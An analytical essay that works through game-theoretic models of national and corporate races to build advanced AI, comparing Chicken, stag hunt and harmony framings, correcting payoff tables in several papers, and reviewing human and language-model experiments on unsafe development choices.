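Abraham and colleagues apply the full cost, c, even when the careful country beats its accelerating rival, although they say that a baseline project produces an AGI with lower risks. Applying c only when an accelerated project finishes first would fit that description better. In the example, the expected cost would then be 0.75c with one racer, because the careful country wins a quarter of the time, and the full c with two.

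This change, which is not in the study, gives a restrained country some influence over the danger, but it doesn't produce Chicken. Chicken requires both that racing alone be tempting, which is true if c is below 2, and that yielding to a racer make sense, which is true only if c is above 6. These conditions can't both hold for any x below one half. When c is between 2 and 6, the game is a stag hunt, and above 6 it is harmony.

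*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* builds a fuller model on this idea. Each state either races toward superintelligence or pauses. A state's safety level, s, is the probability that its system will be safe if it wins. A pause sets s at 1, which means no risk at all, and racing sets it at 0.85. Write s′ for the rival's safety level. A state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C].

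C is the harm from an uncontrolled system, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. W was the payoff for victory in earlier formulas, but here it is the share of a safe victory's value that a state loses by coming second, so the loser gets nothing when W = 1 and does as well as the winner when W = 0. The first bracket covers victory and the second covers defeat. C appears in both because an uncontrolled system harms both states.

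Each state's chance of winning depends on the gap in capability between them and on σ, a measure of uncertainty. Two evenly matched states have equal chances if they choose the same policy. When σ is 0.1, a state that races alone wins about 82 percent of the time. Its paused rival still advances, but more slowly, and wins about 18 percent of the time. If the paused state wins, its system is certain to be safe.

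If only one state races, it has an 82 percent chance of winning and, if it wins, a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, so the overall risk is about 12.3 percent. If both race, the risk is 15 percent. The second racer adds 2.7 percentage points by removing the 18 percent chance that a safe state wins.

Working through the formula for evenly matched states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 gives these payoffs, which the paper does not print:

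| C | T | R | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.50 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Stag hunt |
| 10 | −0.53 | 0.50 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Harmony |

If its rival has paused, a state does better to pause once C, the harm of a catastrophe relative to the value of victory, reaches about 1.6. If its rival is racing, C has to reach about 8.9, because pausing gives up a 50 percent chance of winning and lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2.7 percentage points.

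These thresholds depend heavily on how much speed matters. The paper draws its maps for three combinations of W and σ, and for evenly matched states its formulas give:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Pause against a paused rival | Pause against a racer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

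In the equations of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, σ measures how far luck can overcome a lead or a burst of speed. The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the equations one of the two states always wins. Doubling σ makes racing a less reliable way to win and gives a careful state a better chance of beating a careless one.

The paper sorts the results into four "worlds." In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Trust, they face a stag hunt. In Preemption, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, the only stable outcome is for both to race. In Subversion, the leading state pauses and the weaker one races.

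Subversion looks most like Chicken, because one side yields and the other doesn't. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both chose the same policy, again with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. Under the formulas, the leader pauses against a racing rival once C passes 1.4, while the weaker state keeps racing against a paused leader until C reaches 3.6. Between those values, one pauses and the other races.

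In this case, the leader's restraint cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15 percent under mutual racing to 5.7 percent, because the weaker state wins only 38 percent of the time if it races alone. But the two states couldn't swap roles, as drivers in Chicken can, because the leader would pause and the weaker state would race, each regardless of what the other did.

It is possible to prove that neither state ever has Chicken's preferences in this model. Let λ be the chance that a state loses if both choose the same policy, and let b = (1 − s)/σ measure the boost from racing. The thresholds in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* are:

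- Against a paused rival, pause if C ≥ λW(1 − e⁻ᵇ)/(1 − s) − 1.
- Against a racer, pause if C ≥ λWs(eᵇ − 1)/(1 − s) − 1.

Chicken needs a C below the first threshold and above the second. Before the 1 is subtracted, the second threshold is s·eᵇ times the first, so it is lower only if s·eᵇ is less than 1, or equivalently if 1 − e⁻ᵇ is less than 1 − s. But then the first threshold is below λW − 1, which is negative because λ is less than 1 and W is at most 1, so C would have to be negative.

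There is no Chicken range for any C of zero or more, whatever the other settings are. To have Chicken's preferences, a state would have to prefer a catastrophe to a safe defeat.

The 15 percent risk from racing is less well supported than the algebra. The paper bases it on the survey by Grace and colleagues and an earlier one, both about AI in general rather than one state's project. The paper also assumes that a pause removes all risk, which is generous to the careful state because its system might still go wrong.

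### When the second project brings its own danger

In both the LessWrong post and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the contest ends when the first system is finished. The paper lists this among its limitations. A state that lost the race might still build its own superintelligence, which would change both the chance of losing control and each state's best choice.

Its model is easy to adjust for this. Suppose every state that races eventually finishes its project, each such project has an independent 15 percent chance of ruining both states, and a paused state's system remains safe. The risk is then 15 percent with one racer and about 27.8 percent with two. For evenly matched states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the threshold for pausing falls from 8.9 to 1.6 if the rival races and from 1.6 to 1.3 if the rival pauses.

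In the adjusted model, a state that stays out of the race removes nearly 13 points of risk instead of 2.7. The game still doesn't become chicken with these values, because a danger large enough to make a state yield to a racer is also large enough to stop it from racing alone. As the danger grows, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, over a narrow range, and then to harmony.

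In a reply to a reader, the LessWrong post's author says the point where harmony begins depends on how likely a loser's misaligned AI is to cause doom.

The post gives no formula for that point, but one follows from its payoffs. Let r be the chance that a loser's misaligned system causes doom when the winner's system has not. A state should then yield to a racer if

p > W / (r|D|).

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes harmony at about 11 percent when r is 1 and at 22 percent when r is one half. In both cases it stops being a prisoner's dilemma at 10 percent, and it is a stag hunt from there until harmony begins.

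Even here, the game can't be Chicken if losing is exactly as bad as winning is good, as the post assumes. If losing is only half as bad and r is 1, a state yields to a racer once p passes 8.1 percent but is still tempted to race alone until p reaches 10 percent, so the game is Chicken between those two figures. Changing how much a state minds losing can create such a range only if the second project can do harm of its own.

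The numerical Chicken game from 2018 counts two separate dangers from the start. Two states may develop AI together under a cooperation regime, or either may defect and build its own. The regime has a 90 percent chance of producing a benefit of 10, which the states share equally, and a 10 percent chance of a harm of 9 to each. A private project has a 50 percent chance of giving its owner the full benefit and a 50 percent chance of harming both states. The payoffs are:

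- R = 4.5 − 0.9 = 3.6
- T = 3.6 + 5 − 4.5 = 4.1
- S = 3.6 − 4.5 = −0.9
- P = 5 − 4.5 − 4.5 = −4

This game is Chicken. The rival's project has an expected harm of 4.5, which lowers the state's payoff equally whether the state holds back (S) or races too (P). The state's own project has the same expected harm, but of these two payoffs it lowers only P.

Adding the two harms treats two 50 percent risks as a certainty, or else assumes that a second catastrophe hurts as much as the first. For an event that ruins both states, neither is right. The original model doesn't try other ways of combining the risks, but it is simple to do so:

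| Risk when both defect | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two 50% risks added together | −0.9 | −4 | Chicken |
| Two independent 50% risks, or 75% in all | −0.9 | −1.75 | Chicken |
| One 50% risk, from the winner only | −0.9 | 0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |

The game is therefore still Chicken when the model is corrected to treat the risks as independent instead of adding them, but not if only one system can cause a catastrophe.

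A second, equally important assumption in this model is that the cooperation regime continues after one state defects. The loyal state still collects its expected benefit of 4.5, which is part of what makes yielding attractive, and the defector collects its share too. If a single defection ended the regime instead, T would be 0.5, S would be −4.5 and P would be −4, while R would still be 3.6. The game would then be a stag hunt, even though the two projects would be exactly as dangerous as before.

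Because of the additive rule, the second set of numbers in the 2018 model, offered as a stag hunt, is a harmony game. One state gets 0.19 from mutual cooperation, −4.81 from defecting alone, −4.91 from cooperating alone and −10.1 if both defect. A state with those payoffs should cooperate even against a defector, and the same is true of the other state. When harms add up, the model produces a true stag hunt only if the cooperation regime itself has negative value.

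The model's author suggests that Chicken applies when both states have built a superintelligence but not yet released it, and neither knows whether it will be harmful. The author doesn't claim that Chicken describes the AI race as a whole, and expects such moments to be rare because states developing a technology usually have many chances to coordinate.

### Tables that do not match the text

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma and change its payoffs in three steps:

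| Reason for the change | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing brings catastrophic risks | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation and deterrence reduce the risks | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final table is a stag hunt in which catastrophic risk lowers only P, the payoff when both sides race. But according to their text, most of the risks are already present when only the adversary races. They even describe an objector who infers from this that joining a racer adds only slightly to the danger. They reply that no opponent is certain to race, which does not rebut the objector's claim about the danger.

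Subtracting 1 from each of T, P and S when catastrophic risk is introduced would make the tables match the text. The next step lowers T again because the winner may not dominate, which gives T = 2, R = 3, P = 1 and S = −1. These payoffs already form a stag hunt, even without an increase in R for the benefits of cooperation. The correction strengthens the case against racing first, but by lowering S it also gives a state more reason to race if its rival does.

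Applied literally, the printed method could turn the game into Chicken. If a more serious risk took 3 points from P instead of 1 and left the other cells unchanged, the payoffs would be 4, 3, −1 and 0. A reader who worried more about catastrophe would then conclude that a state should yield to a racer, even though the text gives little reason to think that yielding would make the state safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to trust only the order of their numbers, but the larger deduction changes that order.

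Katzke and Futerman give the fullest account of the dangers to a state that races alone. These include war, loss of control, and the danger that whoever runs a successful system will overpower the state's own democratic institutions. They make racing alone worse than mutual restraint. Holding back alone is worst of all, because the state ends up either ruined or at its rival's mercy, so the game the paper describes in words is a stag hunt.

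Their payoff table has different incentives if read in the usual way, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 10, 10 | 2, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the row player's payoff comes first, a state facing a defector gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is then the best reply to either move, which makes the game harmony. If the column player's payoff comes first, the payoffs are R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, which is a stag hunt. The text describes a stag hunt throughout, so the most likely explanation is that the two numbers are swapped in each cell where one state cooperates and the other defects.

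AI Frontiers' 2025 adaptation of the same work, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*, repeats that states "will only race if they believe others are racing" but includes no payoff table, so it doesn't settle the matter. In October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* still cited the original as unpublished.

The slip matters because the two readings imply opposite responses to a racing rival. If the row player's payoff is listed first, a state should hold back even without any assurance from the other side, and there would be little need for the verification measures that Katzke and Futerman propose. With the corrected table, the earlier stag hunt formula implies that a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 11 percent likely to do the same.

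Even 11 percent is low compared with the threshold implied by an example elsewhere in the paper. In the example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and believes it has a 90 percent chance of controlling it. It estimates a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States stops. In the model, a Chinese victory and a loss of control are equally bad, so the United States goes ahead, because that carries a 10 percent risk of the worst outcome and stopping carries 20 percent. It would stop only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would hold back.

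Katzke and Futerman argue that verification can be imperfect because mutual restraint is so much better than mutual racing. AI Frontiers likewise argues that states will tolerate more imperfect checks when racing has worse consequences. But this depends on the consequences of racing alone. States can tolerate weaker checks when racing alone is dangerous for the racer, since cheating then gains them little. If T, the payoff from racing alone, were 9 instead of 2 in the corrected table, mutual restraint would still be 9 points better than mutual racing, but a state would need to be 50 percent sure that its rival would hold back, instead of 11 percent.

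## How much danger a second racer adds

Most of the formal models described so far treat each racer's carelessness as fixed, so they include the danger from a second system but not the pressure that a second racer puts on the first. A state considering dropping out also needs to know how careful its rival would be without competition.

### Less time, more secrecy and sudden crises

Safety researchers need time to learn how a system behaves and fix the problems they find. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, assumes that the chance of failure after t years of safety research is exp(−λt), where λ measures how fast researchers learn. Halving the time then changes the risk to its square root. If a race leaves half as much time as a lone racer would have taken, it raises a 4 percent risk to 20 percent and a 25 percent risk to 50 percent.

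Nobody has measured λ, and it may rise as AI systems improve. But if a formula like this holds, haste multiplies the risk by the largest factor in projects that would otherwise be fairly safe.

Rivals also have reasons to hide what they learn. A laboratory that learns why its model escaped from a test environment could warn its competitors, but the warning might reveal how the model works. If the laboratory keeps quiet, a competitor can repeat the accident.

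Openness can also be dangerous. Tan argues that a state that sees its rival about to finish may immediately deploy an unsafe system in self-defense. Something similar could happen in a military crisis if a government ordered its laboratories to release a system they had meant to test for another year. Fear of war can therefore make a loss of control more likely. Dropping out of the race removes only part of this danger, because a state with no AI project can still frighten its rival by threatening to attack.

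### When the second project adds little

A second project adds no danger in the winner-only pattern, as long as both states are equally careful and stay that way. It also adds little danger if the two projects share most of their flaws.

Suppose each project has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 36 percent. Now suppose that three quarters of each project's risk comes from a flaw that both share, perhaps because they use the same training method. Then there is a 15 percent chance that both fail together and about a 5 percent chance for each that it fails alone, so the total is about 25 percent. The second project adds about 5 percentage points instead of 16.

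But similar technology may also make competitors rush. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when firms deploy AI whose safety is uncertain, and find that a race to the bottom becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike. They also find that a firm may instead delay to learn from its rival's experience. Waiting makes sense if the firm would survive its rival's mistakes.

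### The careful second racer

A second racer can even lower the risk. Suppose that only the winner's system matters, and that a rival's project has a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe while a more careful state's project has a 10 percent chance. If the careful state stays out, the risk is 40 percent. If it joins and has even odds of winning, the risk is

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25.

The added risk is therefore negative, at minus 15 percentage points. Competition would cancel this benefit if it raised both projects' risks by 15 points, to 55 and 25 percent, since their average would then be 40 percent again. The result is sensitive to other assumptions too:

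| Assumption | Careful state stays out | Careful state joins |
|---|---|---|
| Only the winner's system matters, with even odds | 40% | 25% |
| The careful state wins only one time in five | 40% | 34% |
| Competition adds 20 points to each project's risk | 40% | 45% |
| The rival's risk would be 20% without competition | 20% | 25% |
| Either system can cause the catastrophe, independently | 40% | 46% |

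In the last row, joining makes things worse even though the careful state stays just as careful. Its system may be much safer than the rival's, but it doesn't replace the rival's. The row with a 20 percent risk is easy to overlook because people usually judge a rival's recklessness by watching it race, and the rival might have been more careful without a competitor.

Tan reads public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as versions of this argument, in which each justifies moving fast by pointing to less careful competitors. But at most one of the three can have the safest project.

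*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety, and finds that a cautious public project can improve matters in some environments. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three researchers work, such a project offers a safer route to AGI and also encourages private competitors to take more care. But the project has to be designed to put safety ahead of speed, and a state that keeps to that priority is hardly racing.

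### *Racing to the Precipice*, step by step

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses how careful to be by picking a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and the outcome depends only on that team's system, which is safe with probability s.

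The larger μ is, the more the race depends on talent rather than on cutting corners. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the team's enmity toward the rival.

Start with teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, it gains and loses as follows:

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
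2. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, because the enmity only matters if the system is safe. The gain is therefore εse/μ.
3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The loss is ε/n.

The team stops cutting corners when the gain equals the loss, which gives s = μ/(en). The risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With μ and e both at 1, the risk is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five.

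If each team privately learns its own capability, weak teams cut more corners than strong ones. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the best team wins, but it cuts corners when the runner-up is close behind. The formulas give these risks:

| Enmity (e) | Weight of talent (μ) | Teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
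| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Private information is usually safer than public information when enmity is high, but the reverse can be true when enmity is low. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy may damage trust and so make an agreement harder to reach.

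More teams usually mean more danger, except when information is private and μ is large. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team rarely wins against four others.

A team with no rivals would win whatever it did, so it would choose complete safety. The danger is then zero with one team and 50 percent with two, which resembles the collision assumption. But a restrained state can still be a rival, because it may still be developing AI slowly and the other state may still want to beat it.

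The paper doesn't work out the case where one of two teams commits to complete safety, but its assumptions are enough to do so. When the teams have no information and μ and e are both 1, the other team wins seven times in eight if it stays at the safety level of 0.5 that it would choose in a full race. If it sees the commitment and picks its best reply, it raises its safety level to about 0.82 and wins two times in three.

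| The lone racer | q1 | q2 | T | R | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays as reckless as in a full race | 44% | 50% | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.25 | Stag hunt |
| Becomes more careful | 12% | 50% | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | Chicken |

The second racer adds 6 points of risk if the lone racer stays reckless and 38 points if the lone racer becomes more careful. Whether this race is a game of Chicken therefore depends on how a racer reacts when its rival holds back. With e at 1, the restrained team gains nothing if its rival wins safely, so it does better in the lower row, where its own chance of winning rises from one in eight to one in three.

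### One danger threshold for everybody

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a contest in which every player ends up with a usable technology. Each player chooses how powerful to make its technology, and the same unknown limit applies to all of them. If the most powerful technology exceeds the limit, everyone is ruined. Otherwise the players compete for a prize, and a more powerful technology gives a player a better chance of winning it.

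A player with less power than the leader can loosen its restrictions without adding danger, because the leader alone determines the risk. It therefore keeps loosening them until it catches up. In equilibrium all players are equally reckless, and the player who values victory most determines how reckless they are. Everyone being as reckless as possible is always an equilibrium, but safer equilibria may also exist.

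Polborn works through an example in which risk rises in proportion to power. Let victory be worth a tenth as much as ruin costs, with both measured from a safe defeat. The parameter α measures how strongly an advantage in power improves the odds of winning. The formula gives these risks for the least dangerous equilibrium:

| Competitors | α = 3 | α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
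| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |

Two players who fear ruin ten times as much as they want to win may accept a 42 percent chance of ruin. All of this danger comes from the pressure to keep up. The extra system itself adds none, because a second system at the same level of power can't exceed a limit that the first stays within. A state that holds back while its rival races gains no safety unless the rival then slows down.

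Two competitors are the worst case in this example because a small increase in power is less likely to decide who wins when there are more of them. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, however, the risk keeps rising as the number of firms grows, because splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed.

In all of these models, danger rises when a lone developer gets its first rival, so the disagreement matters mainly because states contain competing companies. If a state with two laboratories withdraws from a race against a state with three, the risk falls only from 80 to 67 percent under the no-information formula from *Racing to the Precipice*, with μ and e set to 1. In Polborn's example with α at 30, it rises from 32 to 39 percent.

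Neither formula accounts for the possibility that laboratories in one country are less hostile to each other than to foreign ones, or that a government can restrain them all. Even so, a state's withdrawal from the race may calm its rival's companies much less than a two-player model predicts.

### Deploying at a loss

Tan's model concerns the moment of deployment. Suppose deploying AGI lowers a state's payoff by 1, the system has a 50% chance of being aligned, and the state that comes second gets nothing. Ruin lowers each state's payoff by 20, whichever state causes it.

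A state that expects its rival to deploy faces the same expected loss from ruin whether or not it goes first, so going first is better if AGI is worth more than 2. A state with no rival can avoid ruin by waiting, so it would deploy only if AGI were worth more than 22. Tan calls the range between 2 and 22 the suicide region, where each state deploys at an expected loss because it expects the other to deploy.

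If the loss from ruin is 200 instead of 20, the lone developer's threshold rises to 202, but the racers' threshold stays at 2. Tan contrasts AI racers, who have no safe option at the last moment, with states in a nuclear standoff. A state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

A state that withdraws well before that moment can have more influence. Tan expects a leader to weigh the full loss from ruin again if monitoring shows that its rival won't be able to deploy for a long time. In the example, this raises the leader's threshold from 2 to 22. The second racer therefore adds a lot of danger, and a state can remove that danger by dropping out early and visibly, but not by hesitating at the end.

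Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar trap among companies. Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. A firm that quits is still exposed to the others' failures, so, as Dziuda told UChicago Harris, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", meaning an AI disaster too small to end the race, would not slow it down, because the estimated harm from ruin cancels out however large it is. This seems too pessimistic even by the model's own equations, because a disaster might also convince both states that their systems are less likely to be aligned, and that probability doesn't cancel out. If it falls from 50 to 10 percent, the racers' threshold rises from 2 to 10.

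### People in an idealized race

These models all make assumptions about how competitors behave. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested people. Pairs of online volunteers played rival companies, and in each round both chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and paid more in every round. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units of play money, worth £2.

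A winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Of 471 recruits, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

| Maximum risk | People analyzed | Unsafe choices after round 1 | Share from South Africa |
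|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 69% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 23% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 43% |

The experimenters had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60. They found no difference (Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size, was −0.03). They added the 10 percent group later, and it chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the other two, with effect sizes of 0.34 and 0.32. Those comparisons are unreliable because the groups played in different months and came from different mixes of countries. After the experimenters adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the differences were no longer statistically significant. People's willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict their choices.

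The prize may help explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe just once wins the whole prize instead of half. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, that one choice carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback.

The opponent's behavior was a much better predictor of a player's choice. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the opponent had just done so. That fits the idea that one rival's recklessness encourages the other's, and that restraint can make a rival at least a little more cautious.

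The finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those further ahead tended to choose Unsafe less often, but the link was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated link was in the opposite direction. The experimenters hadn't planned these analyses, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

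Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much recklessness a rival adds. It also can't show how people act when someone else's failure would ruin them, because only winners could suffer a setback. Losers kept whatever they had earned along the way, so a player who held back was safe from the other's accident.

### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares 420 records of seven language models playing the game with 340 records from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

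The best predictor of what a player would do also differed between models. For Claude Sonnet 5, as for people, it was the opponent's last move. For GPT-5-nano it was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the maximum risk.

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three to five players, using OpenAI models. Recklessness didn't rise steadily with the number of players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent when it was last, as one would expect if falling behind encourages risk. But when the prompt described a company executive with a high tolerance for risk, the model chose Unsafe more often in the lead (63 percent) than in last place (50 percent).

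It is hard to know how much of this behavior is strategic. In a separate check, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. In another test, a card explaining the consequences of each move raised the rate of Unsafe choices from 52 to 61 percent, although the rules were the same. These results are little evidence of how governments would behave, and they don't measure a bystander's exposure, since only a winner can suffer a setback here too.

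### Careless teams among imitators

Both experiments use a game from Han and colleagues, who studied it with virtual players that tend to copy the strategy of whoever earns more. Some players always take precautions, some never do, and some take precautions at first and then copy their opponent's last move.

Let g be the speed of a careless team relative to a careful one, and let p be the chance that a team which never takes precautions suffers a disaster. In a short race for a huge prize, everyone is better off if all teams are careful, provided that

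p > 1 − 1/g.

But with two teams, imitation favors the careful ones only if

p > 1 − 1/(3g).

If carelessness makes a team one and a half times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, carelessness spreads even though it leaves everyone worse off. With three teams the upper threshold rises to 88 percent, and with five to 94 percent, because one careless team can take the prize from all the careful ones.

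People were less predictable than these imitators. Pham and colleagues report that a similar evolutionary model, at one setting, predicted Unsafe play 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time for the three levels of maximum risk. The volunteers played Unsafe between 55 and 65 percent of the time at all three levels.

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, modeled the imitators as teams on networks and found much less carelessness when a few teams had many connections and most had few. This finding may be relevant to an industry with many firms, but two rival states have only one connection, to each other.

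In Han and colleagues' short races, both thresholds stay the same when a careless team's disaster also destroys its careful opponent's earnings. The careful team has already lost the prize, so the disaster can destroy only the small income it earned along the way.

In long races, that income is most of what a team earns. With the standard values and no monitoring, teams that start carefully and then copy their opponent have the advantage over careless ones if p exceeds 25 percent. If a disaster destroys the careful team's earnings as well, p must exceed 50 percent.

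Even in this version, a bystander can lose no more than its earnings, whereas a state could cease to exist. When both teams are careless, each still faces only its own chance of disaster, so a second careless team adds no danger for the first. If either team's disaster ruined both, and the disasters were independent, two careless teams would each keep their earnings with probability (1 − p)² instead of 1 − p. At a p of 50 percent, that would halve each team's expected earnings when both are careless.

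## What a restrained state can do when restraint does not protect it

Unlike a driver who swerves in Chicken, a state that stops its own AI project while its rival races may still lose everything if the rival has an accident. It therefore has reason to keep trying to influence the race after leaving it. Its exposure to such an accident also changes how the rival responds to threats.

### Throwing away the steering wheel

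A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can win at Chicken because the other driver must then choose between swerving and crashing. The tactic works only if the opponent's S is higher than their P. If P is higher, an opponent who sees this has one more reason to keep driving straight.

The next table uses four of the earlier worked cases. It gives a state's payoff if it makes an unbreakable commitment first and its rival then chooses the best reply.

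| Game | q1 and q2 | Commit to racing | Commit to restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 0% and 50% | Rival restrains: 10 | Rival races: 4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 30% and 30% | Rival races: 3.5 | Rival races: 2.8 |
| Stag hunt | 50% and 50% | Rival races: 2.5 | Rival restrains: 6 |
| Harmony | 50% and 75% | Rival restrains: 5 | Rival restrains: 6 |

A commitment to race is very valuable in Chicken, but in the stag hunt it provokes a rival that was willing to hold back. A government that mistook a stag hunt for Chicken might announce that it would race no matter what, expecting a payoff of 10, but receive 2.5.

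Even in Chicken, the tactic may not resolve the conflict if a lone racer is dangerous. With independent risks of 30 percent, a rival that yields still gets less than half of what mutual restraint would give it, so it has strong reason to seek a better outcome. It might bargain with the racer to slow its project, or interfere with that project.

A conditional promise is more useful. If a state could bind itself to hold back as long as its rival did, and to race otherwise, the rival would have to choose between R and P, and R is higher in all four games. Katzke and Futerman discuss such promises, but they doubt that any realistic commitment between states can change the payoffs when survival is at stake. Breaking a public pledge could damage a government's reputation, but that harm is small compared with ruin.

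### A third move: stopping the racer

Besides the two options discussed so far, a state facing a racer can try to stop the racer's project by sabotage or force. This might fail, and it might start a war.

Let F be the higher of S and P, which is the best the state can do without interfering. Let a be the chance that interference works and leaves both states restrained, w the chance that it leads to war, V the value of that war to the state, and K the other costs. If the attempt fails without a war, the state falls back on F. Its payoff is then

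(1 − w)[aN + (1 − a)F] + wV − K.

Stopping the racer is better than both yielding and racing if

(1 − w)a(N − F) > w(F − V) + K.

The left side is the harm the state can expect to avert, and the right side is the expected damage from escalation plus the other costs.

Take the cautious state from earlier, for which a catastrophe is worth −90, and suppose a major war would be just as bad. Let interference work 60 percent of the time and cost 0.3 in other ways. The highest chance of war that the state should accept is then:

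| q1 and q2 | Best option without interfering | Its payoff (F) | Highest acceptable chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 50% | Yield | 4 | 0.9% |
| 5% and 5% | Race | 0.25 | 3.4% |
| 30% and 30% | Race | −23.5 | 21% |

A restrained state should hardly ever risk a war to stop its rival if yielding keeps it safe. But if a rival racing alone has a 30 percent chance of ruining everyone, the state might accept a risk of war that would otherwise be far too high.

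A threat to interfere may also work without anyone carrying it out. In the earlier example of the less cautious state, with both risks at 30 percent, a rival that races alone gets 7, against 6 for mutual restraint. If successful sabotage would return both states to restraint and destroy equipment worth 1 point to the racer, the racer would end up with 5. The threat would then deter a rival that expected the sabotage to succeed more than half the time.

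### What players do when they fall behind

People have acted out this decision in *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game about the race to advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

Usually 8 to 12 people played, in four teams representing the US government, the Chinese government and two technology companies. On each turn, a team chose up to two policy actions and divided its research effort among projects, and could keep either decision secret. The facilitator then resolved all the moves at once. A team that finished a "radically transformative" AI rolled dice to find out whether it was safe. If several teams finished, each rolled separately, and one unsafe system was enough to cause a bad ending, so each team that finished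 added an independent chance of one.

In "quite a few" games, the side that was behind attacked to keep the leader from finishing. Some attacks followed the leader's neglect of safety, but the facilitators also frequently saw strong safety work undone because a losing state started a conflict to escape permanent domination. They came to regard an agreement guaranteeing each side's autonomy as critical. In the payoffs used here, such a guarantee raises L, the value of losing, which weakens one motive for attacking but does not address the risk of a system escaping control.

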